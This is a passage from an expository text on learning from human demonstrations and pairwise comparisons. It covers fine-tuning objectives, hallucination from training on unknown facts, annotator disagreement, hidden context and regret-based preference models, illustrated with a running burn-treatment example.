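$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^{E} \,\|\, \pi_\theta\big) = \sum_{y} \pi^{E}(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi^{E}(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

where the superscript E marks the distribution of answers that the demonstrators write. This quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The ideal result of supervised fine-tuning is thus a policy that gives each answer exactly as often as the annotators do.

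Suppose a hundred annotators answer the burn question, and 60 write B, 30 write A and 10 write C. The loss is lowest, at about 0.90, when the policy gives B, A and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Cutting C to 0.01 and scaling up A and B in proportion would raise the loss to about 1.04, and dropping C altogether would make it infinite. The objective therefore penalises the change a developer would most want, which is for the policy to stop recommending butter.

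Zeng and colleagues call this behaviour mode covering, because the learned distribution spreads over everything the demonstrators did. Reversing the order of the two distributions in the divergence gives a policy that concentrates on the most common answers, though training then requires sampling new answers from the policy. That could remove the butter answer from this example, but only because the answer is rare. In a country where most people put butter on burns, it would remove the water answer instead.

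Training aims for exact copying, but the result is only approximate. Real datasets seldom contain a hundred answers to one question, so the policy has to generalise from many related prompts with one answer each. What it learned from medical text on the internet may also make it give C less often than the annotators did.

The loss also treats every feature of an answer alike. When the annotator writes "Hold it under cool running water for twenty minutes", the water matters a great deal and the choice of "hold" hardly matters, but both add a term of the same form. The loss has no term for answers to avoid. In the choice model of the previous section, the frequency of B depends on what the annotators want, which answers they could have written and what they write by habit. Supervised fine-tuning reproduces the combined effect without separating these causes. It therefore avoids the burn learner's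 mistake of growing confident in a wrong account of what the annotator wants, but it reproduces her brevity whatever the reason for it.

Copying has another weakness in long answers. In training, the policy predicts each word from text that a person wrote, but in use it continues its own text. An annotator who never recommends butter also never shows how to go on after recommending it, for example by taking it back. Lambert summarises the classic analysis of imitation, in which such mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length, and feedback on the learner's own attempts can reduce this to growth in proportion to length. He cautions that the result is only an analogy for language models. Zeng and colleagues cite recent work in which imitation does not get worse over long tasks, provided that training minimises the loss exactly, which nobody can guarantee for a large neural network.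 If the problem occurs in practice, corrections have an advantage because people make them where the model went wrong.

### Answers that no model would have offered

Lambert describes how a model that has only learned to predict text may continue "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?" and similar questions. An annotator could compare many such continuations without seeing the answer "Paris". Reinforcement learning has the same problem, because it can strengthen only answers that the model sometimes gives. A demonstration adds the missing answer to the data. A developer could also include a human-written answer in a comparison, but someone would have to write it first.

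The size of this advantage depends on the model, and *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of open models, shows it shrinking. Meta's team compared 180 human demonstrations with answers from the model it had fine-tuned on such data, and found the model's answers "often competitive". The team then moved effort from demonstrations to comparisons, arguing that a model may try ways of writing that even the best annotators would not think of, while people can still judge the result. If so, comparisons can include answers that would be missing from demonstrations. The check was small and the report gives no score for it, so it supports Meta's decision better than it supports any general ranking of people and models.

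Some learning methods depend on the demonstrator being more skilled than the learner. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (Brown, Ek and Mullins, 2025) treats a good demonstration as preferable to anything the learner currently does or will do later. The method doesn't have to guess which options the demonstrator was choosing between, because it compares the demonstration with the learner's own behaviour instead. This is reasonable when the demonstrator is more skilled. But if the policy can already write A and a hurried annotator demonstrates B, the method records that B is better than A, which she may not believe.

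### What else could have produced the answer

A demonstration may reflect its writer's skill rather than what she wants, and skill is the best documented of the alternatives. Meta's team set aside millions of examples from other datasets, many of which it found too similar or too poor in quality, and collected 27,540 of its own. *Llama 2* reports that the smaller set gave notably better results, and that data from different annotation companies led to models of markedly different quality. If demonstrations mainly recorded what people want from a chatbot, the choice of company should matter much less, unless the companies' annotators happened to want different things. Companies differ in hiring, training, pay and the time they allow, and the finding does not separate the effects of these differences.

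According to the same report, even proficient annotators vary a great deal in how they write, a model trained on their answers learns the poor ones too, and the model can't outperform the most skilled writers. These are the team's reflections, and the report includes no experiment that isolates them. The first two are what we would expect from the training loss. The third is more doubtful, because each annotator has lapses that the others don't share, and a model that gives the most typical answer could be more consistent than any one of them.

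Limited time or the way annotators are paid can lead them to write shorter answers than they are able to. An annotator paid a fixed fee per answer earns more per hour by writing B, the shorter answer, than by writing A, whatever she thinks of the two. The short demonstrations in InstructGPT are equally consistent with this incentive and with a belief that users like short answers. An annotator's answer also depends on what she knows, because she can't include advice about rings that she has never heard.

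An annotator's instructions can completely override what she wants. *Llama 2* prints a demonstration in which a user asks for a brutal roast with swearing, and the response declines and suggests constructive feedback. One annotator wrote both the request and the refusal. Together they are good evidence of how she understood Meta's safety rules, but they don't show whether she wanted to be insulted or would have minded it.

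The person who submits a demonstration may also not have written it. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that around 30% of crowd workers summarising texts online used a language model when nobody told them whether they could. Asking workers not to, and making it harder by disabling copy and paste, cut the use by about half. Summaries written with a model's help were good but resembled one another, and workers who had been asked not to use a model left out more of the essential information. A developer who enforces human authorship may therefore get worse answers. The estimate comes from anonymous crowd work in 2023, so the rate among screened contractors today could be much higher or lower.

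An answer that an annotator pastes in is still some evidence of what she wants. If she read it, she presumably thought it good enough to submit. But approving the only answer in front of her is far weaker evidence than choosing it from everything she might have written, which is the choice the formula models.

### When the writer knows more than the model

A demonstration can do harm even when the annotator is right and writes exactly what she means. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in a 2023 talk at Berkeley, and the researcher Leo Gao made a related one in a 2021 post, *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*.

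The annotator writes that the user should cool the burn for twenty minutes, which she knows to be true. If the model has already learned this fact in earlier training, the demonstration teaches it to state the fact when asked. If it hasn't, it has no basis for choosing "twenty" over "five", but the demonstration still trains it to give a figure. Even though the demonstration is true, the model may learn from it to produce a confident figure whenever a question calls for one. The result is hallucination, where a model presents false statements as fact. Conversely, an annotator who is unsure of the time and leaves it out may teach a model that has learned the fact to omit it.

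If the argument is correct, nobody can tell from the text alone whether a demonstration is good training material, because the same words can help one model and mislead another.

#### The test on closed-book questions

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled test on a base version of Google's PaLM 2, which had not been trained to follow instructions. They used short factual questions such as "What is the capital of Toledo District?" To find out which questions the model could already answer, they first wrote ten prompts for each question, with different worked examples. For each prompt, they took the model's single most likely answer and drew 16 more at random.

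They then sorted the facts into four groups. For "highly known" facts, the model's most likely answer was always correct, and for "maybe known" facts it was sometimes correct. For "weakly known" facts, the correct answer appeared only among the random draws. For "unknown" facts, which made up 36% of the dataset, it never appeared. Next they fine-tuned copies of the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested them on new questions.

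The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training at the point of best performance on a separate set of questions, usually after five to ten passes through the training data, the model had learned only a few of the unknown facts. Removing all the examples with unknown facts then made almost no difference. After 50 passes, when the model had learned everything in the dataset, those examples were clearly harmful.

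A simple equation summarised the results:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3 \cdot \frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3 \cdot \frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

The two N terms count the known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far, and |D| is the size of the dataset. Each unknown example learned lowered accuracy slightly more than each known example raised it. The equation accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy.

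Gekhman and colleagues also trained models on one group of facts at a time. The accuracies below are percentages:

| Facts used for training | All test questions, best stopping point | All test questions, 50 passes | Highly known questions, best stopping point | Highly known questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Maybe known | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
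| Weakly known | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |

Long training on unknown facts made the model wrong on nearly half of the questions it had been most sure about. Training on maybe-known facts gave 69.9% accuracy on other maybe-known questions, compared with 60.1% for training on highly known facts. Training on facts that a model can only sometimes recall apparently helps it to use other facts of that kind.

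#### How well this fits the argument

The experiment supports the practical warning better than the explanation. Every training example gave an answer, so all the models learned to answer everything. The study measured damage to facts the model already had, but Schulman's argument is mainly about questions the model can't answer.

Gekhman and colleagues think that the model learned a habit of answering without support from its own knowledge. They point out that the harm spread to kinds of question absent from the training data, so learning unknown facts about where places are could spoil answers about who founded a company. But damage to stored facts could produce the same pattern. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) repeats the basic finding and calls it factual forgetting. Accuracy on questions outside the training set peaked at 93% in the first pass or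 two, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model took in new facts. When the researchers left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed level, so fine-tuning alone was not the cause. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) suggests a third mechanism, in which newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

Gekhman and colleagues describe a study by Kang and colleagues (2024) that comes closer to the original claim. When a fine-tuned model was asked a question it could not answer, its response resembled the training responses to other questions it could not answer. If annotators had answered those questions confidently, the model gave a confident answer too.

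A different response to unknown questions should then teach a better habit, and Gekhman and colleagues tested this. In a dataset of half known and half unknown questions, they replaced the answer to every unknown question with "I don't know". At the best stopping point, the model trained on the original data answered every test question and got 43.0% right. The model trained on the relabelled data answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all questions, correct answers fell from 43% to about 36%, and wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%. With the relabelled data, further training no longer reduced accuracy on the questions the model answered. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much a user minds a false answer compared with no answer.

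These results come from short trivia answers, and the 2024 study used a single model. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) lists later work that finds the same effect in long-form writing and, at the level of single claims, in ordinary instruction data. The evidence that new facts in demonstrations can increase false statements is therefore fairly strong, but the reason remains unclear. It is harder to say how much this happened in any particular product. The number of passes over the demonstrations is a poor guide across different models and datasets, because the harm began after one or two passes in the 2026 experiment and after five or more in the 2024 one. InstructGPT's 16 passes were therefore not necessarily riskier than *Llama 2*'s two.

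### Doing a task and teaching it

Writing "I don't know" where the model has no knowledge is a strange kind of demonstration, because it may not show what the annotator herself would say. She may know the answer and would give it if the user asked her, but she withholds it because the model will learn from what she writes.

Ho and colleagues studied this difference in *Showing versus doing* (2016). People moved through a grid of coloured tiles towards a goal. Some colours were safe and others lost them points. One group only had to do the task, while the other had to show an observer which colours were safe. The second group changed their routes to make this clear, for example by stepping on safe tiles they had no need to cross. These routes were less efficient but more informative. Even a standard learning algorithm, built on the assumption that people were only doing the task, inferred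 the rewards better from them.

This might suggest that a learner should always assume that it has a teacher. Milli and Dragan argued in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) that the opposite assumption is safer. They consider a person and a robot who both benefit when the robot learns the person's goal. A literal person just does the task, and a literal robot responds as well as possible to such a person. A pedagogic person chooses the behaviour that works best with a literal robot, and a pragmatic robot responds as well as possible to a pedagogic person. If U is the benefit to both, with the person listed first, then

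$$U(\text{literal}, \text{pragmatic}) \le U(\text{literal}, \text{literal}) \le U(\text{pedagogic}, \text{literal}) \le U(\text{pedagogic}, \text{pragmatic})$$

Each step in the ordering holds because one party switches to its best response to the other. The pragmatic robot has both the best and the worst outcomes, and the literal robot has the two in the middle. Milli and Dragan also tested the two robots on demonstrations from real people. The literal robot did better even when the people were teaching, although the ordering puts the pragmatic robot ahead in that case. The pragmatic robot's advantage depends on people teaching as its model predicts, and the real teachers apparently did not.

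Someone who writes a demonstration to teach a preference can end up choosing a wrong answer, as the earlier burn question shows. An annotator who wants brevity values B and C equally. If she writes B, a literal learner becomes about 64% sure that she wants brevity, but if she writes C, the butter answer, it becomes about 93% sure, because somebody who wants detail would almost never write C. So if she cared only about teaching the learner that she prefers short answers, she should write C, even though it is wrong.

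That would make sense only if the learner were inferring a reward. A policy trained by supervised fine-tuning copies the text, so it would learn to recommend butter. People in Ho and colleagues' experiment could take a detour across a safe tile because the observer was trying to work out what the tiles were worth. A learner that copied them would have taken the detour too. For a learner that copies, the most useful demonstration is usually the answer we want it to give, and doing the task is no different from teaching it unless the learner lacks the knowledge behind the answer.

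It is uncertain whether annotators think they are doing the task or teaching the model. They know that their answers will train a model, and someone who adds "never put butter on a burn" when the user had not mentioned butter may be teaching. Someone with forty prompts to finish in a morning is probably just doing the task. Milli and Dragan's ordering also assumes that both parties want the same result, but an annotator paid per answer has other interests. The instructions could settle much of this by specifying whether annotators should write what they would say themselves or what the model ought to say.

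### Who writes demonstrations now

As of 2026, most demonstrations used to train chatbots probably come from other models. Lambert judges that synthetic generation "has largely won" for this kind of data, because stronger models write better answers than most people can supply in quantity. He makes an exception for some of the hardest reasoning problems. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, one of the best available datasets was No Robots, a set of about 10,000 examples written by people. By the time of Tülu 3 and DeepSeek R1, models were writing most of the examples.

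Open datasets of this kind are probably too large for people to have written. OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 collection of reasoning examples, contains about 10 billion tokens by Lambert's estimate. At the median length of InstructGPT's demonstrations, that would be more than 250 million answers. Less is certain about the leading commercial models, because their developers have not published full details of their training. The developers may pay experts to write solutions to the hardest problems, and those few examples could matter more than their number suggests.

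A model-written demonstration is a different kind of evidence about what people want, because no person chose its words. The advice to remove rings reflects the training of the model that wrote it, including whatever earlier annotators preferred. People still influence the data by choosing the prompts, the model that writes the answers and the rule that filters them. The answers the filter keeps reflect what these people want, so the filter is closer to an evaluator judgement than to a demonstration. The knowledge gap also remains, since a large model that writes answers for a small one will often know more than the small one does.

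### Checks that suit demonstrations

Developers usually measure the success of supervised fine-tuning by how well the policy predicts demonstrations held back from training. This tests how well the policy copies, so a policy that predicted the butter answer exactly as often as it appears in the demonstrations would do very well.

To find out who wrote an answer, a developer needs a record of how it was written. A keystroke log can show whether the annotator composed the answer, pasted it or edited a draft. If she edited a draft, a developer who kept it can treat her answer as a correction. Developers can also train a separate model on each annotation company's data and compare the models. This can reveal that something about the work is affecting the answers, but finding out what would require changing the pay, the time or the instructions one by one.

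The developer can check whether an annotator stands by her answer by showing it to her later alongside some of the model's answers, without saying who wrote which. If she prefers one of the model's answers, her demonstration was limited by what she could write. Asking a second annotator to answer the same prompt tells us less. The two answers can be quite different even when either person would be happy to receive either one, and they will agree if both people share the same mistaken belief.

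Finding false claims requires comparing them with an outside source. *Stick to What You Know* describes the standard procedure, which splits a text into single claims, retrieves evidence for each and checks whether the evidence supports it. This would catch the false claim about butter, but not the true statement that the model has no basis for. To find that statement, a developer would have to question the model before training, as Gekhman and colleagues did. The developer could then remove the example or change its answer. According to Gekhman and colleagues, the developers of Llama 3 already took care to match their examples to what the model had learned earlier. The method took 170 answers per question in the 2024 study, and it is easiest to apply to facts with one short answer. To apply it to answer A, a developer would have to test the water, the twenty minutes, the rings, the dressing,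 the ice and each of the warning signs separately.

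## What a pairwise comparison shows

In a pairwise comparison, an annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and chooses one, so the data include the answer she rejected. With a demonstration, we have to guess what other options the person had, which makes the choice hard to interpret.

The person comparing two answers does not choose which answers she sees. Many come from the current policy, so they leave out any advice that the policy never gives. Developers also build some pairs on purpose. Lambert's *Lecture 8* describes sampling one answer to a prompt with an extra instruction, such as writing only in lower case, and another to the same prompt without it. The developer then records the first answer as preferred without anyone comparing the two.

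The response form also limits what an annotator can report. Anthropic's annotators for the early Claude models used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so they had to favour one answer. Other forms have five points, with a tie in the middle. An annotator who finds two answers equally good can report this only on the five-point form, and most developers reduce her response to "chosen" and "rejected" anyway.

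### When both answers are bad

A comparison only ranks two answers, so the butter answer, C, can win if the alternative, D, recommends toothpaste. Suppose that 80 of 100 annotators choose C. For another user with the same question, the policy produces the detailed answer, A, and the short answer, B, and 80 of 100 annotators choose A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, both results imply a score difference of about 1.4. The choices between C and D don't show that both answers are harmful, and training on them would move the policy from recommending toothpaste to recommending butter.

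More data helps only if someone adds a better answer for annotators to judge. If they also compare C with B, which is better, C's score will fall below B's. A tie doesn't show whether the answers are good either, because a tie between two bad answers, such as butter and toothpaste, looks the same as a tie between two excellent ones.

Comparisons between paths of equal length don't fix a zero point for reward, and this can also change what a system does. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe a vehicle that loses one point for every move until it reaches a goal. If we add two points to the reward for every move, any two paths of equal length gain the same amount, so people's choices between them give no evidence of the change. But every move now earns a point, so the best policy is to keep moving and never reach the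 goal.

This problem doesn't affect a chatbot that gives one answer per prompt, since adding a constant to every answer's score doesn't change which answer scores highest. It matters when a system can choose how many steps to take or whether to answer at all. To learn whether the chatbot should recommend butter or send the user to a pharmacist, a developer needs comparisons between those two responses.

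### What turns choices into scores

Developers who fit scores to comparisons usually assume that all annotators share one reward function, that their errors are independent, and that errors become rarer as the gap in quality grows.

Extra annotators are useful to the extent that their errors are independent. If five people each independently have a 70% chance of choosing the better answer, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. But if all five grew up with the same belief about butter, the majority may be no more reliable than any one of them.

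The assumption about gaps lets a learner convert a percentage into a score difference. If 99% of annotators prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one, the difference is about 4.6. Now suppose they compare B with the butter answer, and only 40% know that butter is bad for burns. Those 40% choose B and the rest choose at random, so B wins 70% of the time and the difference is about 0.8. Judged by these scores, the spelling mistake would be more than five times as bad as the dangerous advice. Under this model, the score difference depends on how many people notice a flaw and agree about it, which can be very different from how much the flaw matters.

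### How often annotators agree, and why they don't

InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they chose at random between two answers. This overall rate can't distinguish annotators who share one reward but judge it with some noise from a population divided on most questions. Agreement would be about 73% if every annotator had an 84% chance of choosing the better answer in every pair, but also if everyone agreed on 45% of the pairs and split evenly on the other 55%.

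Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked at the individual choices in two more recent datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs and could call a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators judged each of about 12,000 pairs, but they gave each answer its own score from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues derived preferences from the differences in score. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had more than a slight preference.

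| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Diverging pairs | 39% | 24% |
| Pairs where annotators strongly preferred opposite answers | 11% | 15% |
| Weighted kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect) | 0.268 | 0.389 |

With four annotators, someone is more likely to dissent. At InstructGPT's rate of agreement, a group of four would be split on about half of all pairs, so these figures don't show that agreement has fallen since then. A dataset's public version can also make agreement look higher than it was. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out the examples with high disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues had to put them back.

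They then read samples of the diverging pairs and assigned causes to each. A pair could have several, so the columns add up to more than 100%:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
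| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets, so a split between A and B on the burn question would be typical. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences and not from annotator error. The evidence that preferences play this role is good, in that most of the splits have a sensible explanation. But the researchers inferred the causes from the texts, and they agreed only moderately with each other about them, with a kappa just under 0.6. Each annotator also judged a pair only once. Someone who chose the long answer might have chosen the short one the next day, and the resulting split would look the same as a disagreement between two people with settled tastes.

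The same study tests the assumption about gaps. If annotators disagree mainly when two answers are close in quality, they should disagree most on pairs with similar scores. Zhang and colleagues tested whether score differences from several ordinary reward models could identify the pairs where annotators strongly preferred opposite answers. The models got between 0.40 and 0.49 on a measure where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect detection gets 1.

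One of the models, a Bradley-Terry model trained on MultiPref, gave its favoured answer an average 79% chance of winning when annotators agreed on a winner, and 66% when most of them called a tie. So score differences shrink when people agree that two answers are about equally good, but not when people have strong and opposite views. The models predicted individual choices only about 65% of the time, so they are a rough measure of quality. Even so, the results do not fit well with the idea that disagreement is mostly noise that appears when two answers are close in quality.

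### Hidden context

An annotator's choice depends partly on whether she wants detail, but the reward model receives only the prompt and the answers. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such information hidden context. The term covers anything that influences choices without appearing in the training data, including who the annotator is and which instructions she was following.

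Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers in the order X, Y, Z, and 40% rank them Y, Z, X. All of them have firm opinions and make no mistakes. On the burn question, X could be the detailed answer, Y the short answer and Z the butter answer, if the second group cares mostly about length. X wins a majority vote against either Y or Z, by 60% to 40%.

Now fit one score per answer, with each pair appearing equally often in the data. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the scores will follow each answer's average win rate, a rule that voting theorists call the Borda count. X wins 0.6 of its comparisons with Y and 0.6 with Z, for a total of 1.2. Y wins only 0.4 against X but all of its comparisons with Z, for a total of 1.4. Z's total is 0.4. So Y gets the highest score. If we set X's score at 0, the best fit gives Y about 0.3 and Z about −1.2, with these predictions:

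| Pair | Actual share choosing the first answer | Share the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 60% | 42% |
| Y against Z | 100% | 82% |
| X against Z | 60% | 78% |

The scores give the wrong winner for the first pair, and more data of the same kind would not correct this. Y might still be a sensible answer, since everybody ranks it first or second and 40% rank X last, but no one decided to choose answers on that basis.

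The result also depends on which pairs the developer collects. If comparisons of X with Y are more than twice as common as each of the other two kinds, X gets the highest score. This could easily happen during training, because the policy stops producing Z as it improves, and more of the pairs then compare X with Y. The highest-scoring answer would change even though the annotators' preferences had not.

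Comparisons also omit how much each person cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families and would prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose one point from reading about the grant, and the other 20% gain twenty points because it lets them afford college. Mentioning the grant adds 3.2 points on average, but 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the average benefit, even with unlimited data.

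They also show when hidden context does little harm. If it affects people's valuations of every answer in the same way, independently and with the same spread, the fitted scores rank the answers correctly by average benefit. The ranking can go wrong when some answers matter enormously to a few people and most answers don't. Examples of such answers are information about a grant and a list of warning signs for an infected burn.

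The instructions given to annotators can also be hidden context. For one public dataset, Anthropic asked annotators to choose the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half and on both together, then gave them pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which people design to get harmful responses from a chatbot. The model trained on harmlessness alone scored the harmful answer higher on 4% of the prompts, and the model trained on helpfulness alone on 52%. The combined model did so on 25%, because its training data didn't show which instruction the annotator was following in each comparison.

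### Outcomes or decisions

Even annotators with the same wants and the same instructions may be comparing different things. In tasks with several steps, they usually watch or read two fragments of behaviour. Most RLHF methods assume that they add up the rewards within each fragment and tend to choose the larger total, which researchers call the partial return. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead compare how far each fragment departs from the best decisions available. They call this quantity regret. When every action has a certain result, it is

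$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big(\text{partial return} + V^*(\text{end})\big)$$

where V* is the largest total reward obtainable from that point onwards. The regret model puts negative regret in place of reward in the Bradley-Terry formula, so the fragment with less regret is more likely to win.

Suppose the vehicle is five moves from its goal and each move costs a point. In the first fragment it moves two steps closer, and in the second it moves two steps away. Both fragments have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The best possible total from the start is −5. After the first fragment the vehicle can still achieve that total, so the regret is zero. After the second it needs seven more moves, for a total of −9 and a regret of 4. The regret model predicts that about 98% of choices will favour the first fragment, which is much closer to what most people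 would do.

Knox and colleagues also describe a car speeding towards a wall it has not yet hit, and another that escapes a crash with a scrape. The first has lost no points so far, but few of us would say it was driven better. Similarly, in a conversation about a burn, one chatbot might first ask how large the burn is while another gives advice at once. An annotator judging the outcome so far would prefer the advice, while one judging the decision might prefer the question.

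The distinction mostly disappears for single, complete answers. The two models make the same predictions if both fragments begin at the same point and run to the end with no chance involved. The distinction matters for long conversations and for systems that carry out tasks over many steps.

When chance is involved, judgements of decisions can show whether a risk is worth taking, which judgements of outcomes can't. Suppose a safe action is worth 0 points and a gamble has an even chance of losing 10 points or winning a prize. The gamble is worth taking if the prize is 11 points, but not if it is 9. A perfectly consistent annotator who compares outcomes will rank the prize above the safe result and the safe result above the loss in both cases. An annotator who compares decisions will prefer the gamble in the first case and the safe action in the second. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited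 comparisons based on regret are always enough to determine the best policies, even without noise. This result requires a stronger assumption about annotators, who have to recognise the best decision when they see it. Knox and colleagues accept that this will be less true where people have less expertise.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when annotators judge decisions but the learner assumes they judge outcomes. The learner estimates how much each step loses compared with the best available step, but treats that estimate as reward. A system that avoided such losses would still behave well in the same setting. But the best step loses nothing whether the situation is hopeless or easy, so these estimates would be a poor guide to which situations are worth avoiding.

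Knox and colleagues collected comparisons from online workers who directed a delivery vehicle around a grid, and found that regret predicted their choices better than partial return. Using regret to model the choices also led to policies that scored better on the reward the workers had been taught. A grid with visible coins and obstacles is a favourable setting for regret, because people can easily work out the best route.

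### Changing the labels without changing the reward

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) used a similar delivery game to test whether how comparisons are collected changes the result. The researchers randomly assigned participants to groups that differed in what they saw, what they were taught or what question they were asked. Before comparing any paths, everyone learned how many points each thing in the game was worth. A survey afterwards tested whether participants had understood the game and paid attention, and the researchers removed the data of those who had not. Because all groups had learned the same point values, differences between them should mostly reflect how people turned those values into choices.

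In one experiment, the screen displayed either the score so far or the regret beside each path, with no instruction to use it. In another, participants practised judging paths by one of these quantities, with feedback, and the final question also named that quantity. In one version of this experiment, they trained on the delivery game and were then tested on a different game with a spaceship. The last experiment changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", and the other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

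The table gives the percentage of choices that matched the targeted quantity:

| What changed | People per group | Quantity targeted | Control group | Changed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on the screen | 39 to 43 | Score so far | 48.6 | 75.3 |
| | | Regret | 55.9 | 75.8 |
| Training | 10 | Score so far | 53.7 | 75.5 |
| | | Regret | 68.8 | 75.4 |
| Training, then a different game | 10 | Score so far | 60.0 | 86.3 |
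| | | Regret | 72.9 | 72.6 |
| Wording of the question | 9 | Score so far | 54.8 | 65.2 |
| | | Regret | 69.9 | 68.7 |

In every control group, regret matched more choices than the score so far did, which supports Knox and colleagues' account of what people do by default. Training and displayed numbers moved choices by around 20 percentage points in most cases, and a single change of wording moved them by about 10 points when it targeted the score so far. Attempts to increase the use of regret had less effect, perhaps because people were already using it. Participants who learned the regret rule and then a second game found it harder to concentrate than those who learned the simpler rule.

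The groups in the training and wording experiments were very small, and the significance tests treat each choice as a separate observation, even though each person made about 50 choices. The large effects are probably real, but the smaller ones could come from a few unusual participants. A follow-up experiment tested question wording in a game with random events, with ten people per group, and found no significant shift towards the intended rule.

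In the training experiment, participants taught to follow the score so far (partial return) rated their agreement with that rule at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 6.3 for those taught regret. The partial-return group still applied their rule in three-quarters of their choices, so their labels are good evidence of the rule they had learned but much weaker evidence of which path they thought better. Labels that fit the assumed model more closely also didn't always produce a better reward function. The partial-return group's labels produced worse results than the control group's, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to what partial return leaves undetermined.

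#### Beliefs about what the system can do

An annotator who compares decisions also needs some idea of what will happen next, which depends on the system's abilities. A short road along a cliff is the better route for a perfect driver but a terrible one for a clumsy driver. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested whether annotators' beliefs about a system's abilities influence their comparisons.

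Researchers recruited 259 people online. One group watched a video of a simulated self-driving car obeying traffic laws and overtaking safely, another watched the car drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each showing a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. The researchers excluded people who failed attention checks, then randomly removed others to leave 46 in each group.

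People who had seen the crashes favoured cautious driving more than people who had seen the good driving did (p = 0.015). The effect size (Cliff's delta) was 0.31, which means that, ignoring ties, a random person from the first group would be more cautious than a random person from the second about 65% of the time. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence, and attention checks and other filters removed more than 40% of the participants, so the effect among ordinary annotators could differ. The videos may also have made people think about the dangers of driving in general, but participants who had seen the crashes wrote more critical comments about the car's own skills.

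In a simulation with artificial annotators, Dandekar and colleagues varied how often a system made random moves near a cliff and how often the annotators believed it did. In three of the four settings, the system performed best when the belief was correct. When it moved at random half the time, its average return was −7.4 with annotators who knew this and −8.5 with annotators who expected perfect control. The chatbot equivalent would be an annotator who thinks the model can't tell a mild burn from a serious one. She may prefer "see a doctor" to answer A even though she thinks A would be better advice from a competent source.

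Both sets of experiments are also evidence that annotators' errors are not independent. A training session, a question or a video biases a whole group of annotators in the same direction, and adding more annotators from that group does not cancel the bias.

### Whether comparing is easier and more reliable

Lambert gives the standard argument for comparisons, that people can reliably say which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. His example is a pair of short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Most readers could choose one in a few seconds, and many would struggle to write either. He states this as a general observation and cites no measurements.

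The claim that comparing takes less effort than writing is plausible for poems and other short texts, but less so when the answers make factual claims. An annotator who first reads about removing rings in A doesn't know whether it is good advice or padding, and checking could take longer than writing B. Judging regret is even harder, because she has to work out what the best decision would have been.

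The agreement figures offer little support for the claim that comparing answers is more reliable than scoring them. Direct comparisons in MultiPref had a lower kappa (0.268) than preferences derived from separate scores in HelpSteer2 (0.389). The two datasets used different prompts, answers and annotators, so this does not show that scoring is more reliable either. A fair test would have the same people write, compare and score answers to the same prompts, then repeat each task some weeks later.

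In a pairwise comparison, the learner knows which options the annotator chose between, and the annotator can recognise a good answer that she couldn't have written. Comparisons also avoid the problem that people use rating scales differently, so one person's 6 out of 7 may be another's 4.

### Finding errors in comparisons

Showing an annotator the same pair twice, some days apart and with the positions swapped, measures how consistent she is. Without this, a developer can't tell whether two annotators disagree because they have different tastes or because both are guessing. The developer also needs to keep every individual choice, because a majority label hides their disagreement.

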